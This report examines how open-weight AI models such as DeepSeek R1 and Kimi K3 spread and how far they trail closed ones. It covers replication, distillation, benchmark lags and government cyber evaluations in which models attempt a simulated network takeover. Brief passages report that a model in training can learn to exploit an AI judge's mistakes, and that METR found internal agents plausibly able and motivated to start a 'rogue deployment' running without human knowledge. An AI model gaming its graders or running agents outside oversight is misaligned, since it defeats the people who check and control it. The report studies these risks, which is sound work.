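R1-Zero's average score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for secondary-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The training took 10,400 steps and included about 5.3 million attempts. Nobody showed the model how to solve a problem, but its answers grew longer, and it began to check its working and try other approaches.

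R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese and English. To make R1, DeepSeek started again from the base model and fine-tuned it on thousands of readable examples. It then alternated between reinforcement learning and further fine-tuning. R1 scored 79.8% on the same competition.

The method depends on a reliable checker. DeepSeek avoided using another AI model to judge answers to reasoning tasks, because the model in training can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. For writing, where no simple program can recognise a good answer, the researchers trained with an AI judge only briefly. They nevertheless expected machines to surpass people at tasks with a good checker. Programming is one such task, and much of AI research consists of programming, so a published method for training models to program better is directly relevant to recursive self-improvement.

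### The first months after the release

Within days of R1's publication, Jiayi Pan and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, reported that a model with only 3 billion parameters, trained with R1's basic method, had learned to check its own work in a number game. The computing cost less than $30. On 28 January Hugging Face announced Open-R1, a project to publicly rebuild the data and training code that DeepSeek had not released. Neither effort had reproduced R1, but the Berkeley experiment confirmed that the method worked on a small scale.

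By September, Huan Sun of Ohio State University thought that R1 might have inspired, in some way, almost all of that year's work on reinforcement learning for language models. Researchers at OpenAI reportedly suspected that R1 had been trained on their models' outputs, which DeepSeek denied. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who reviewed the *Nature* paper, told Scientific American that other laboratories' replication attempts suggested DeepSeek's training recipe was good enough by itself.

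The distilled models spread the ability further. For the largest, DeepSeek fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama, an American open-weight model, on R1's answers. Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B* compares it with closed models from late 2024:

| Test | DeepSeek's distilled model, January 2025 | OpenAI's o1, December 2024 | Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 |
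|---|---|---|---|
| Hard school mathematics | 90% | 95% | 57% |
| Mock AIME competition | 51% | 73% | 8% |
| Graduate-level science | 56% | 77% | 55% |
| Mixed tasks | 55% | 76% | 59% |

The distilled model did much better than Anthropic's model in mathematics but no better in science or on mixed tasks. Distillation had transferred skill in mathematics to the smaller model without making it equal to o1 overall.

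R1 was also cheap to use. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1, about 27 times as much. On 31 January OpenAI released a smaller reasoning model, o3-mini, at $4.40. In June it cut the price of its larger model o3 by 80%, from $40 to $8. R1 probably added to the pressure to cut prices, but they were already falling. OpenAI had charged $60 for GPT-4's output in March 2023 and $10 for GPT-4o's by late 2024.

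On 27 January, a week after the release, Nvidia's shares fell 17%, wiping about $590 billion off the company's value. This was then the largest one-day loss for any company in US stock market history. Many shareholders apparently concluded that if DeepSeek could train such a model so cheaply, AI companies would need fewer chips.

The companies bought more chips instead. Alphabet, which owns Google, spent about $52 billion on data centres and other capital projects in 2024. In February 2025 it planned to spend $75 billion that year, and it raised the figure to $85 billion in July and $91–93 billion in October. The day after R1's release, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion in data centres over four years. They must have negotiated it well before they saw R1, so the timing is not evidence that DeepSeek prompted it.

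### How much of this openness caused

In January 2025, DeepSeek offered a strong reasoning model, R1, at a low price and also published its weights and method. A closed R1 at the same price would probably have had some of the same effects.

| What followed | What most likely led to it | If R1 had been cheap but closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reproductions | The paper | Slower, because researchers would have had to guess the recipe |
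| Distilled models | The weights and the licence | Fewer, and only with DeepSeek's permission |
| Price cuts by rivals | R1's low running cost, and the freedom of any company to host it | Some pressure, limited by how many users DeepSeek's own chips could serve |
| Nvidia's fall | The reported cost of training | Much the same, if investors had believed the figure |
| Rivals' higher spending | Mostly plans and trends that predated R1 | Much the same |

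The evidence for the lag claim is therefore good. Before R1, a university group that wanted to train a reasoning model had to work from OpenAI's hints and scattered research. R1's release provided a tested recipe, a base model and permission to use both.

The frontier claim has much less support. OpenAI already had its own method and had announced o3, which was well ahead of o1, on 20 December 2024, a month before R1 appeared. Google had also released an experimental reasoning model that December. R1 was a cheaper and more open version of an ability that at least two leading companies already had.

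Anthropic is a less clear case. It released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, five weeks after R1. Five weeks is too short to develop such a model from scratch, so the company must have started earlier, but it might still have learned something useful from DeepSeek's paper, then or later. Closed companies can read everything that open developers publish and don't have to disclose what they used. Evidence that openness advanced the frontier is therefore likely to remain scarcer than evidence that it shortened the lag, whichever effect is larger.

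OpenAI's announcement had also helped its followers. They learned from it that large-scale trial-and-error training worked and that models gave better answers when they worked for longer, so they knew which line of research was worth a big investment. A leading company reveals this much by releasing a product, whether or not it also releases the weights.

### How developers reuse each other's methods

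This sharing extended beyond R1. Technical reports from 2025 and 2026 describe open developers regularly borrowing from one another, sometimes within months, and often fixing problems in what they borrow.

Muon, for example, is an *optimiser*, the rule that decides how to change a model's weights after each batch of training data. The usual optimiser, AdamW, adjusts each weight more or less separately. Muon treats a whole table of weights together and evens out the update so that a few directions of change do not dominate. Jordan, Jin and colleagues released it publicly in *Muon* (2024), with tests on small models. A later paper, *Muon* (2025), found that training with Muon reached the same quality of prediction as training with AdamW, using 48–52% of the computation. If that held for the largest models, switching to Muon would help a developer's main training run about as much as doubling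 the number of chips.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI found that Muon could make training unstable on bigger models. A transformer's *attention* mechanism scores each earlier word by how much it matters to the current one. In a test on a model with 53 billion parameters, some of these scores rose above 1,000, which can make training fail. Moonshot's fix, QK-Clip, shrinks the weights that produce a score whenever the score passes a limit. If the limit is 100 and a score reaches 400, QK-Clip halves both sets of numbers that are multiplied to produce the score, which brings it back to 100. According to *Kimi K2* (2025), the company then trained a model with about a trillion parameters on 15.5 trillion tokens without any sudden jumps in its error.

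Kimi K2 also borrowed much of its design from DeepSeek-V3, with changes such as 384 specialised sub-networks instead of 256. DeepSeek soon borrowed in return, using Muon for its next large model and crediting both Jordan's group and Moonshot in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). DeepSeek estimated that this model still trailed the leading closed models by some months. Another developer's report, *Motif 3* (2026), describes using both Muon and QK-Clip.

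American companies helped Muon spread. PyTorch, the project behind a widely used AI programming library, has publicised its use in Kimi K2 and the GLM models of the Chinese company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu. NVIDIA built support for Muon into its software for training large models. Closed laboratories can use that software as easily as open ones, so Muon is a plausible case of open work helping frontier developers, though a leading company may already have had something as good.

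Z.ai's GLM-5 borrowed DeepSeek's method for handling long texts. In ordinary attention, each token is compared with all the tokens before it, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation. DeepSeek Sparse Attention first quickly selects the earlier tokens that seem relevant, then computes attention over only those. In *GLM-5* (2026), Z.ai reported that this cut the attention computation for long texts by a factor of about 1.5 to 2.

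Z.ai adapted its model to DeepSeek's method with 20 billion tokens of training, about one forty-seventh of the 943.7 billion that DeepSeek had used. DeepSeek went first and had to establish that the method worked. Z.ai also published its experiments with other shortcuts. One simple scheme cut a small model's score on a long-text test from 75% to 45%, whereas DeepSeek's method lowered a different small model's score by less than half a percentage point. A third developer that reads Z.ai's report can skip those experiments.

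Borrowing continued in late 2026. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 in July, and K3.1 Pro followed on 4 November. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Moonshot replaced 24 of K3's 93 attention layers in the newer model with a version of DeepSeek's sparse attention. Those layers select at most 2,048 earlier positions for each token, or about 1.6% of a 128,000-token text. Raschka also noted that one component of Kimi K3 was essentially the same as one in Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3 Ultra, so Chinese developers borrow from American ones too.

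### An American product built on a Chinese model

The American company Cursor, which makes a programming tool, went further and reused a whole model. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company compared several base models and chose Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5, a successor to K2. Cursor trained the model further on a large collection of code, then used reinforcement learning on realistic programming tasks.

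Composer 2 scored 73.7% on a public test of software repairs in several programming languages and 61.7% on a test of work in a computer terminal. Cursor said these results were comparable to the best systems of the time. Cursor had reached roughly that level in programming without paying to train the original trillion-parameter model, the most expensive part of the process.

For reinforcement learning, Cursor used a variant of GRPO that incorporated other researchers' corrections. The original method divided an answer's score by its length, so each word of a long wrong answer received a smaller penalty than each word of a short wrong one. This could teach a model to give longer answers when it was wrong. Cursor removed the division, following a published variant called Dr. GRPO.

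Cursor also stopped dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose four attempts all solve a problem, but one scores 0.99 instead of 1.00 because its code is slightly untidy. The original formula gives that attempt an advantage of −1.73, the same as it gives a completely wrong answer among three right ones. Without the division, the untidy attempt gets −0.0075 and the wrong answer −0.75, which better reflects the difference between them.

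These corrections support Bostrom's argument that outsiders can find mistakes that the original developers miss. Subbarao Kambhampati, who reviewed the R1 paper for *Nature*, similarly said in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* that DeepSeek had revealed its methods, so others could verify and improve the algorithms. But here, better understanding made the method more powerful as well as more reliable, and anyone may use the improved version.

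Composer also helps answer whether licences matter. Copyright protects the text of a paper and the code published with it, but not the idea, so DeepSeek could not have controlled the use of GRPO with a stricter licence. It would have needed a patent or secrecy. A licence can restrict the use of weights, however. If Moonshot had banned commercial use of K2.5, Cursor would probably have chosen another base model, because a company with paying customers has a lot to lose in court, but it could still have learned from Moonshot's reports.

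### Do open rivals hurry the leaders or take away their profits?

Open release could also affect the frontier through competition, even if the leading companies learn nothing from it. One argument is that cheap open rivals force the leaders to release better models sooner. The opposing argument is that these rivals slow the leaders by taking profits that would have paid for the next round of training.

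Both effects occur because a leader can charge high prices only until others offer something similar. Suppose a company spends $3 billion training a model and earns $500 million a month from it until an open-weight model matches it. If that takes twelve months, the company earns $6 billion and can pay for a larger model. If it takes five months, the company earns $2.5 billion and loses $500 million overall. The shorter period gives it a strong reason to finish its next model quickly but leaves it less money to spend on that model. This hypothetical example shows why the same open model could speed up releases for a year or two and later slow them down.

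An open rival can cut prices on a much larger scale than a closed one. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026 because it lacked the chips to serve them. If the weights had stayed private, the customers it turned away would have had to wait or go to a competitor. In Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution explained that publishing the weights lets a company use computing power other firms have built. A chip shortage therefore does less to protect the leaders' prices.

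Most of the evidence that open rivals make the leading companies hurry comes from what people have said. On the day Nvidia's shares fell, Sam Altman wrote on X that a new competitor was invigorating and that OpenAI would bring some releases forward. OpenAI released o3-mini four days later, but it had already promised in December to release that model around the end of January. Even an early release would show only that OpenAI had launched a finished model sooner. Competition would advance the frontier by much only if it made companies start larger training runs or do research faster.

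James Landay of Stanford expects competition from Chinese developers and smaller American laboratories to push the leading companies to release stronger open models. This has partly happened, as OpenAI and Google now publish open-weight models but keep their best models private. Because the open models are weaker than the companies' best closed ones, they spread abilities that already exist. Their release supports the claim that open models lag behind closed ones more than the claim that competition speeds up progress at the frontier.

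The profit argument has the better-documented mechanism. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, pointed out that cheaper rivals, whose models customers can adapt and run themselves, challenge the high-priced business of the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic. The price gap between R1 and o1 shows how large the challenge could be. But lower prices do not necessarily reduce profits, because customers may use much more of a cheaper service, and the cost of running a model also falls.

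So far the predicted fall in investment has not happened. Nvidia's shareholders in effect bet in January 2025 that spending would fall, but Alphabet planned a large increase the next month and raised that plan twice by October. That counts against the idea that one strong open model is enough to stop the spending. It doesn't rule out a smaller effect, since nobody knows what Alphabet would have spent without DeepSeek. Companies also build data centres because they expect profits years later, so a loss of income could take a long time to affect their budgets.

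If it does, it will affect some companies more than others. Google can pay for frontier training from its advertising business, while OpenAI and Anthropic depend much more on selling access to their models and on investors who expect those sales to grow. A long price war could therefore leave fewer companies at the frontier without necessarily slowing the richest one.

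## Kimi K3: how far open models trail closed ones, and why

Moonshot AI opened its model Kimi K3 to paying users on 16 July 2026 and published the weights eleven days later. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly three times as many as Kimi K2. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the page that accompanies the download, lists a score of 67.5% for K3 on DeepSWE, a programming test, compared with 70% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 73% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, both closed models. GLM-5.2, probably the best open-weight model of the month before, scored 46.2%.

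The release alarmed many people in the American industry and government. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* said it had shocked Silicon Valley and reported that the Trump administration had considered sanctions against Chinese laboratories. According to Scientific American, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thought K3 was a very good model but wrote on X that a world dominated by open-weight models could end in "full AI communism". Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody had used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work, but they thought K3 and Z.ai's later GLM-5.3 could do many of the programming and agent tasks that had made Anthropic a lot of money.

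### What it takes to run K3

In *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, Willison (2026) gave the download size as 1.56 terabytes. Moonshot stores most of the weights as 4-bit numbers, and each block of 32 shares an 8-bit scaling factor, so these weights take up an average of 4.25 bits each. At that size, the model's weights would take up 2.8 trillion × 4.25 / 8 = 1.49 trillion bytes, or 1.49 terabytes. Parts of the model that need more precision probably account for the remaining 0.07 terabytes.

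To answer at a normal speed, the model has to fit entirely in the fast memory of AI accelerators, the specialised chips in data centres. Moonshot's page lists a Dell server with Nvidia B300 chips as suitable hardware. Each B300 has 288 gigabytes of memory, so it takes six of them just to hold the model's 1,560 gigabytes of weights (1,560 / 288 = 5.4).

| Chip | Memory | Chips needed to hold K3 |
|---|---|---|
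| Nvidia B300, a recent data-centre chip | 288 GB | 6 |
| Nvidia H200, from the generation before | 141 GB | 12 |
| Nvidia H100, widely used since 2023 | 80 GB | 20 |
| Nvidia RTX 5090, a top gaming chip | 32 GB | 49 |

These are minimums, because the chips also need memory for the text they are processing. In practice an operator would probably use a server with eight B300s, which costs several hundred thousand dollars. A home computer could in principle run K3 much more slowly by reading weights from its disk, because the model uses only 104 billion of its parameters for each token. Reading those weights, about 55 gigabytes, would take five to six seconds per token with a fast disk, so an answer of 20,000 tokens would take more than a day.

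Any company, university or criminal group that can buy or rent a large server can therefore run K3 itself, while everyone else needs a hosting company. On the day Moonshot released the weights, Willison found seven companies offering K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter, most of them at Moonshot's own price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. These hosts can keep logs and ban users, but someone who rents only the chips and loads the weights privately avoids that supervision.

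The hardware barrier also falls quickly, as Toner pointed out. In *Open-weight models*, the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer chip match the frontier within a year. GLM-5.3, announced a month after K3, matched K3's score on one general index with about a quarter of the parameters.

### How researchers date an open model

Researchers measure the lag by taking an open model's test score, finding the first closed model that scored at least as well, and counting the time between the two releases. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applied this method to the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier. But the best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. The 3.4-month lag measures how long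 ago a closed model first matched GLM-5.2, so it doesn't show how long an open model would take to reach 60.

No single test works for long, because models soon get nearly everything right. Researchers therefore combine many tests using *item response theory*, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of the tasks and the ability of the models together. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, uses a scale on which 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten:

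chance of success = 1 / (1 + 10^((difficulty − ability) / 400))

A model has a 50% chance of solving a task when its ability equals the task's difficulty, and about a 91% chance (ten-to-one odds) when its ability is 400 points higher.

Even with a common scale, the lag in months depends on which closed models and dates one uses to convert points into time. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) reports an average gap of 8 points on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index since January 2026 and equates it with four months. It compares the gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, but OpenAI released those models eight and a half months apart. Epoch AI has also estimated that the frontier rises by 14 points a year, and at that pace 8 points would take almost seven months.

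The scores are uncertain too. In Epoch AI's data, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, with a plausible range from 148.4 to 159.3. The bottom of that range is below the score of GPT-5, which was then eight months old, and the top almost equals the best closed score of the same week. Some of this uncertainty probably affects every model's score in the same direction, so comparisons between models are more reliable than the ranges suggest, but any single model's lag is still a rough estimate.

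### The British and American cyber tests

The most detailed public measurements of the gap concern hacking. In July 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with earlier closed models on two kinds of test.

The narrow test had 70 tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a code. A technical person with little security experience could do 18 of them, while the eight hardest needed at least ten years of it. Each model had five attempts at every task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

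For the longer test, AISI's experts built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 computers. To take it over, an attacker must complete 32 steps in order, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a seven-month-old model that had not been at the frontier even when new.

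AISI concluded that open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months in hacking, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. It trusted the 70 tasks more than the simulated networks, because it had few networks and couldn't tell whether a model got stuck for lack of hacking skill or because it lost track of a long job. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them. A full run on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, compared with $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which is also open.

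CAISI independently reached similar dates. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 matched the hacking ability of Opus 4.6 from February, about four months earlier, and the overall ability of GPT-5.2 from December 2025, six months earlier.

The two institutes then tested K3 together, four days before Moonshot released the weights. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) put it well ahead of GLM-5.2 and well behind the American frontier:

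| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached in the 32-step attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete takeovers of the network in ten runs | none | 1 | 6 or 7 |
| Software flaws, out of 41, that the model used to run its own code | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |

K3's single success matters more than its average because an attacker can try again. If every attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, ten attempts would have a 65% chance of at least one success. But the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. In a real company, the nine failures might well get the attacker caught. K3 also made no progress on the most serious kind of exploit, where an attacker gets a program to run arbitrary code. K3 tried everything the testers asked, so its safeguards do not explain the result.

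### Why the figures disagree

| Who measured | What | Open models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Hacking | Released January–September 2025 | 6–10 months |
| Epoch AI | General index | October 2025 estimate | 3 months |
| Edwards and Emberson | General index | January–May 2026 | 4 months |
| yaroslavvb | General index | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 3.4 months |
| CAISI | General ability | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 months |
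| AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | Assembling furniture from photos | September 2026 estimate | 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6–7 months |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. On a public set of graduate-level science questions, CAISI measured GLM-5.2 at 91.4% and Claude Opus 4.8 at 90.9%. Both scores are too close to the maximum for the questions to separate the models. Developers can also train on public tests or similar tasks. On CAISI's private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's programming between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on this private test.

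Closed models' safeguards can also make the gap look smaller. K3 beat Fable 5 by 42 to 35 on a test of very long programming jobs, but Fable 5's public version triggered fallbacks on 35% of the tasks, and Moonshot acknowledged that this may have lowered Fable 5's score. The government institutes switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability. Their approach is better for judging how dangerous a model could be, though a customer choosing between services would care more about how the public version performs.

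The gap between open and closed models narrowed on one general index during 2026. In April, the best open models scored 54 and the best closed model scored 60, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). By August, K3 and GLM-5.3 had 60, while the leader, Claude Opus 5, had 63, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reported. In *Prediction*, Dborin extended the trend line for the same index and predicted a frontier open model on 3 December 2026. In November, Artificial Analysis' *オープンウェイトモデルの比較* ranked Moonshot's K3.1 Pro and Tencent's Hy4 at the top of the open-weight models, but the strongest publicly available models were still closed.

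Most 2026 measurements put open models about three to seven months behind closed ones, with no steady trend. AISI found that the lag in hacking had shrunk since 2025, while Epoch AI found that the general lag had grown slightly between October 2025 and May 2026. AISI warned that its figures could not be used to predict how soon open models would match the large jump in hacking ability that closed models made in April 2026. K3's failure with the most serious exploits suggests that this jump was hard to copy.

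### From months to ability

A lag in months means more when models improve quickly. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures their ability by the length of task they can complete, where length is the time a skilled person needs. It times people on many tasks, then fits a curve showing how a model's chance of success varies with task length. The model's *time horizon* is the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which is always much shorter and better indicates how much work a model can do without supervision.

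If the time horizon doubles every *D* months, a lag of *L* months corresponds to a ratio of

closed model's task length / open model's task length = 2^(*L*/*D*)

The Decoder reported that Lyptus Research used 291 hacking tasks to estimate the horizon, meaning the length of task a model can handle, and found that it has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. Lyptus also estimated that open models lag by 5.7 months, so by its figures a closed model could handle tasks twice as long as an open one could. The last column below assumes a faster pace because the Lyptus estimate ends with models from early 2026.

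| Lag | Ratio if the horizon doubles every 5.7 months | Ratio if it doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 4 months | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 7 months | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| 10 months | 3.4 | 5.7 |

At the slower pace, when the best closed model can do a ten-hour job, an open model four months behind can do a job of about six hours, and one seven months behind can do a job of a little over four hours.

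Extra computing can offset part of the gap. When Lyptus let GPT-5.3-Codex use ten million tokens instead of two million, its time horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. With horizons doubling every 5.7 months, that 3.4-fold gain equals about ten months of progress. A cheap open model with a large token budget might therefore match a newer closed model with a small one. But a larger budget doesn't always help, because some open models got stuck in the AISI network with most of their tokens unused.

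The ratio also hides sudden differences. K3 exploited none of the 41 flaws to run its own code, while the best American models exploited 20, and no ratio of task lengths would have predicted K3's zero. The horizon is becoming hard to estimate for frontier models. METR's January 2026 test suite had only 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

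### Chips, methods and quick releases

Chinese developers have far fewer advanced chips than their American rivals, partly because of US export controls that began in 2022. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Scientific American that Chinese laboratories talk about the shortage all the time. Moonshot's own results show a small sign of it, since the company ran some tests of K3 on H20 chips, which Nvidia designed to satisfy the export rules, instead of the more powerful H100 specified in the official set-up.

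The lag would be much longer if it depended only on computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Its more speculative estimates are 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5 and 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4. Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 on Epoch AI's index, between Grok 4's 147.4 and GPT-5's 150. It caught up with Grok 4 in about six and a half months and, if those estimates are right, used roughly one eighty-sixth of the computation.

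A follower can do this because it doesn't repeat the leader's failed experiments, and because methods improve in the meantime. Moonshot credits K3's new design with about 2.5 times the efficiency of K2's, which would let a company get as much from 40 chips as it previously got from 100. Moonshot published the design, so American companies can use it too, as they can Muon, and they have more chips to use it on.

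Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, thought that fast releases were probably the largest reason Chinese models stay so close to American ones. He estimated that Z.ai releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months, partly for testing. Z.ai uses those months to keep improving its own model. Chinese laboratories may also be buying the same simulated reinforcement learning tasks that American data companies sell to American laboratories. If Lambert is right, the measured lag would grow if American companies tested less.

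### The dispute over distillation

American officials emphasise another explanation, that Chinese companies distil closed American models by training their own models on the answers. They can collect these answers through the closed model's ordinary service. At $15 per million tokens, a million answers of 10,000 tokens each would cost $150,000, a tiny fraction of the cost of training a leading model. The American companies can limit this by hiding their models' reasoning and banning suspicious accounts. But Lambert mentioned a recent paper that had extracted hidden reasoning by simple methods, and wondered why American companies had not fixed the problem sooner.

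On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July (Reuters, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, 2026). Distillation is indeed common, and it is not illegal in itself. DeepSeek expressly invited people to distil R1, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing models.

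Sources disagree about how much distillation contributes. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has asked for a crackdown on distillation and tighter chip controls, and his company would benefit from both. Lambert did not consider distillation the major factor. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 from the same base model as GLM-5.2 and improved it only by further training, mostly reinforcement learning on a larger and more varied set of tasks. Lambert pointed out that developers can't copy the tasks, or the software for running them at scale, by collecting another model's answers.

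That argument is good but incomplete. Z.ai used AI agents to build some of those tasks and separate AI graders to check them. If closed American models did any of this work, their contribution to GLM-5.3 would be hard to distinguish from distillation. Z.ai has not disclosed the data specific to GLM-5.3, so outsiders cannot tell whether this happened.

The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain why K3 is weak at writing exploits. This is plausible, because the public versions of closed models block much of this work, so a company that trained on their answers would see few examples. But a shortage of chips or suitable training tasks could produce the same weakness. GLM-5.3 scored far better than K3 on the same test a few weeks later, so at least one open developer found a way to acquire the skill.

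Distillation probably saves trailing labs time and money, especially on skills that show clearly in written answers. It is less likely to be the main reason for progress on long tasks, where a model learns from its own attempts. Nobody has published an estimate of how far open models would lag without it.

Distillation also weakens the case for blaming openness, because the alleged copying starts from closed models. If governments banned open weights, Moonshot could still distil Fable 5 and sell the result as a service, but it couldn't give everyone else a copy. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of use are also a kind of licence, and if the accusations are true, those terms did little to stop determined companies in another country.

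### Models that the public cannot test

Every lag in the table starts from the day a closed company released its model, but the company had the model before that, sometimes for a long time. OpenAI presented o3's results on 20 December 2024 but did not release the model until 16 April 2025. An open model that matched it in October 2025 would have been six months behind counting from the release, and ten months behind counting from the presentation. Open developers hold their models back for much less time. Moonshot, for example, published K3's weights eleven days after the service opened.

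Lambert suspected that the unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic are much stronger than anything Z.ai or Moonshot has in-house. METR, an outside organisation, examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in the first half of 2026. Its *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that AI agents working inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge.

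A private lead could also grow if the company uses its best model for AI research. To test this idea, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, where they held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing, staffing and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, by METR's main estimate, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

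METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, though it thought other causes had mattered more in late 2025. The main weaknesses of this analysis, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, are that other reasonable ways of analysing the tests give anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4 times. Many of the tests also have clear right answers, which real research often lacks. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration within a year.

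In a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

If the pace at the frontier has doubled, the same lag in months now means a larger gap in ability. If an open developer stays six months behind while the time horizon doubles every 5.7 months, the closed model can handle tasks about twice as long. If the doubling time halves, the closed model can handle tasks more than four times as long, even though the lag is still six months. The open developer would also have to double its pace to stay only six months behind.

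Open developers have some of the same help. On PostTrainBench, which tests whether an AI can improve another model by training it, K3 scored 36.6, compared with 41.4 for Fable 5 and 34.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. So closed public models are no longer the only ones that can assist with AI research. But research also takes chips to run the AI assistants and the experiments they propose, and the American companies have a large advantage in chips. A small group with only K3's weights could not start a loop of self-improvement that would compete with theirs.

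METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) presents METR's conclusions but discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The company evidently believes that published knowledge still speeds up its rivals, as defenders and critics of openness both assume. Its secrecy may preserve the lead, but it also prevents governments and the public from checking how large that lead is.

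## OLMo and INTELLECT: building AI without a large company

Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek give away their weights, but they are well-funded companies, and any of them could stop. If open AI depends on a few such firms, a government could slow it by pressuring them. Some non-profits, universities and small companies are trying to build strong models in the open without a large company's backing. If they could reach the frontier on their own, the frontier claim would be true in its simplest form, and it would be hard to find anyone with the power to halt development.

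### A model published with its whole history

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), the Seattle non-profit that makes OLMo, publishes nearly everything it produces while building a model. With *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released the final weights, training text, code, logs and copies of the model from intermediate stages of training. The European Open Source AI Index lists the licence for the largest finished version, Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, as Apache 2.0, which is permissive.

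This lets researchers do experiments that open weights alone don't allow. After R1, many groups tried reinforcement learning on open-weight models without knowing what was in those models' training data. If that data included the test questions, even meaningless rewards could raise a model's score as much as correct rewards. Ettinger and colleagues ran the same kind of experiment as DeepSeek's R1-Zero, but on a base model whose training data anyone can search. They first removed practice questions that overlapped with that data.

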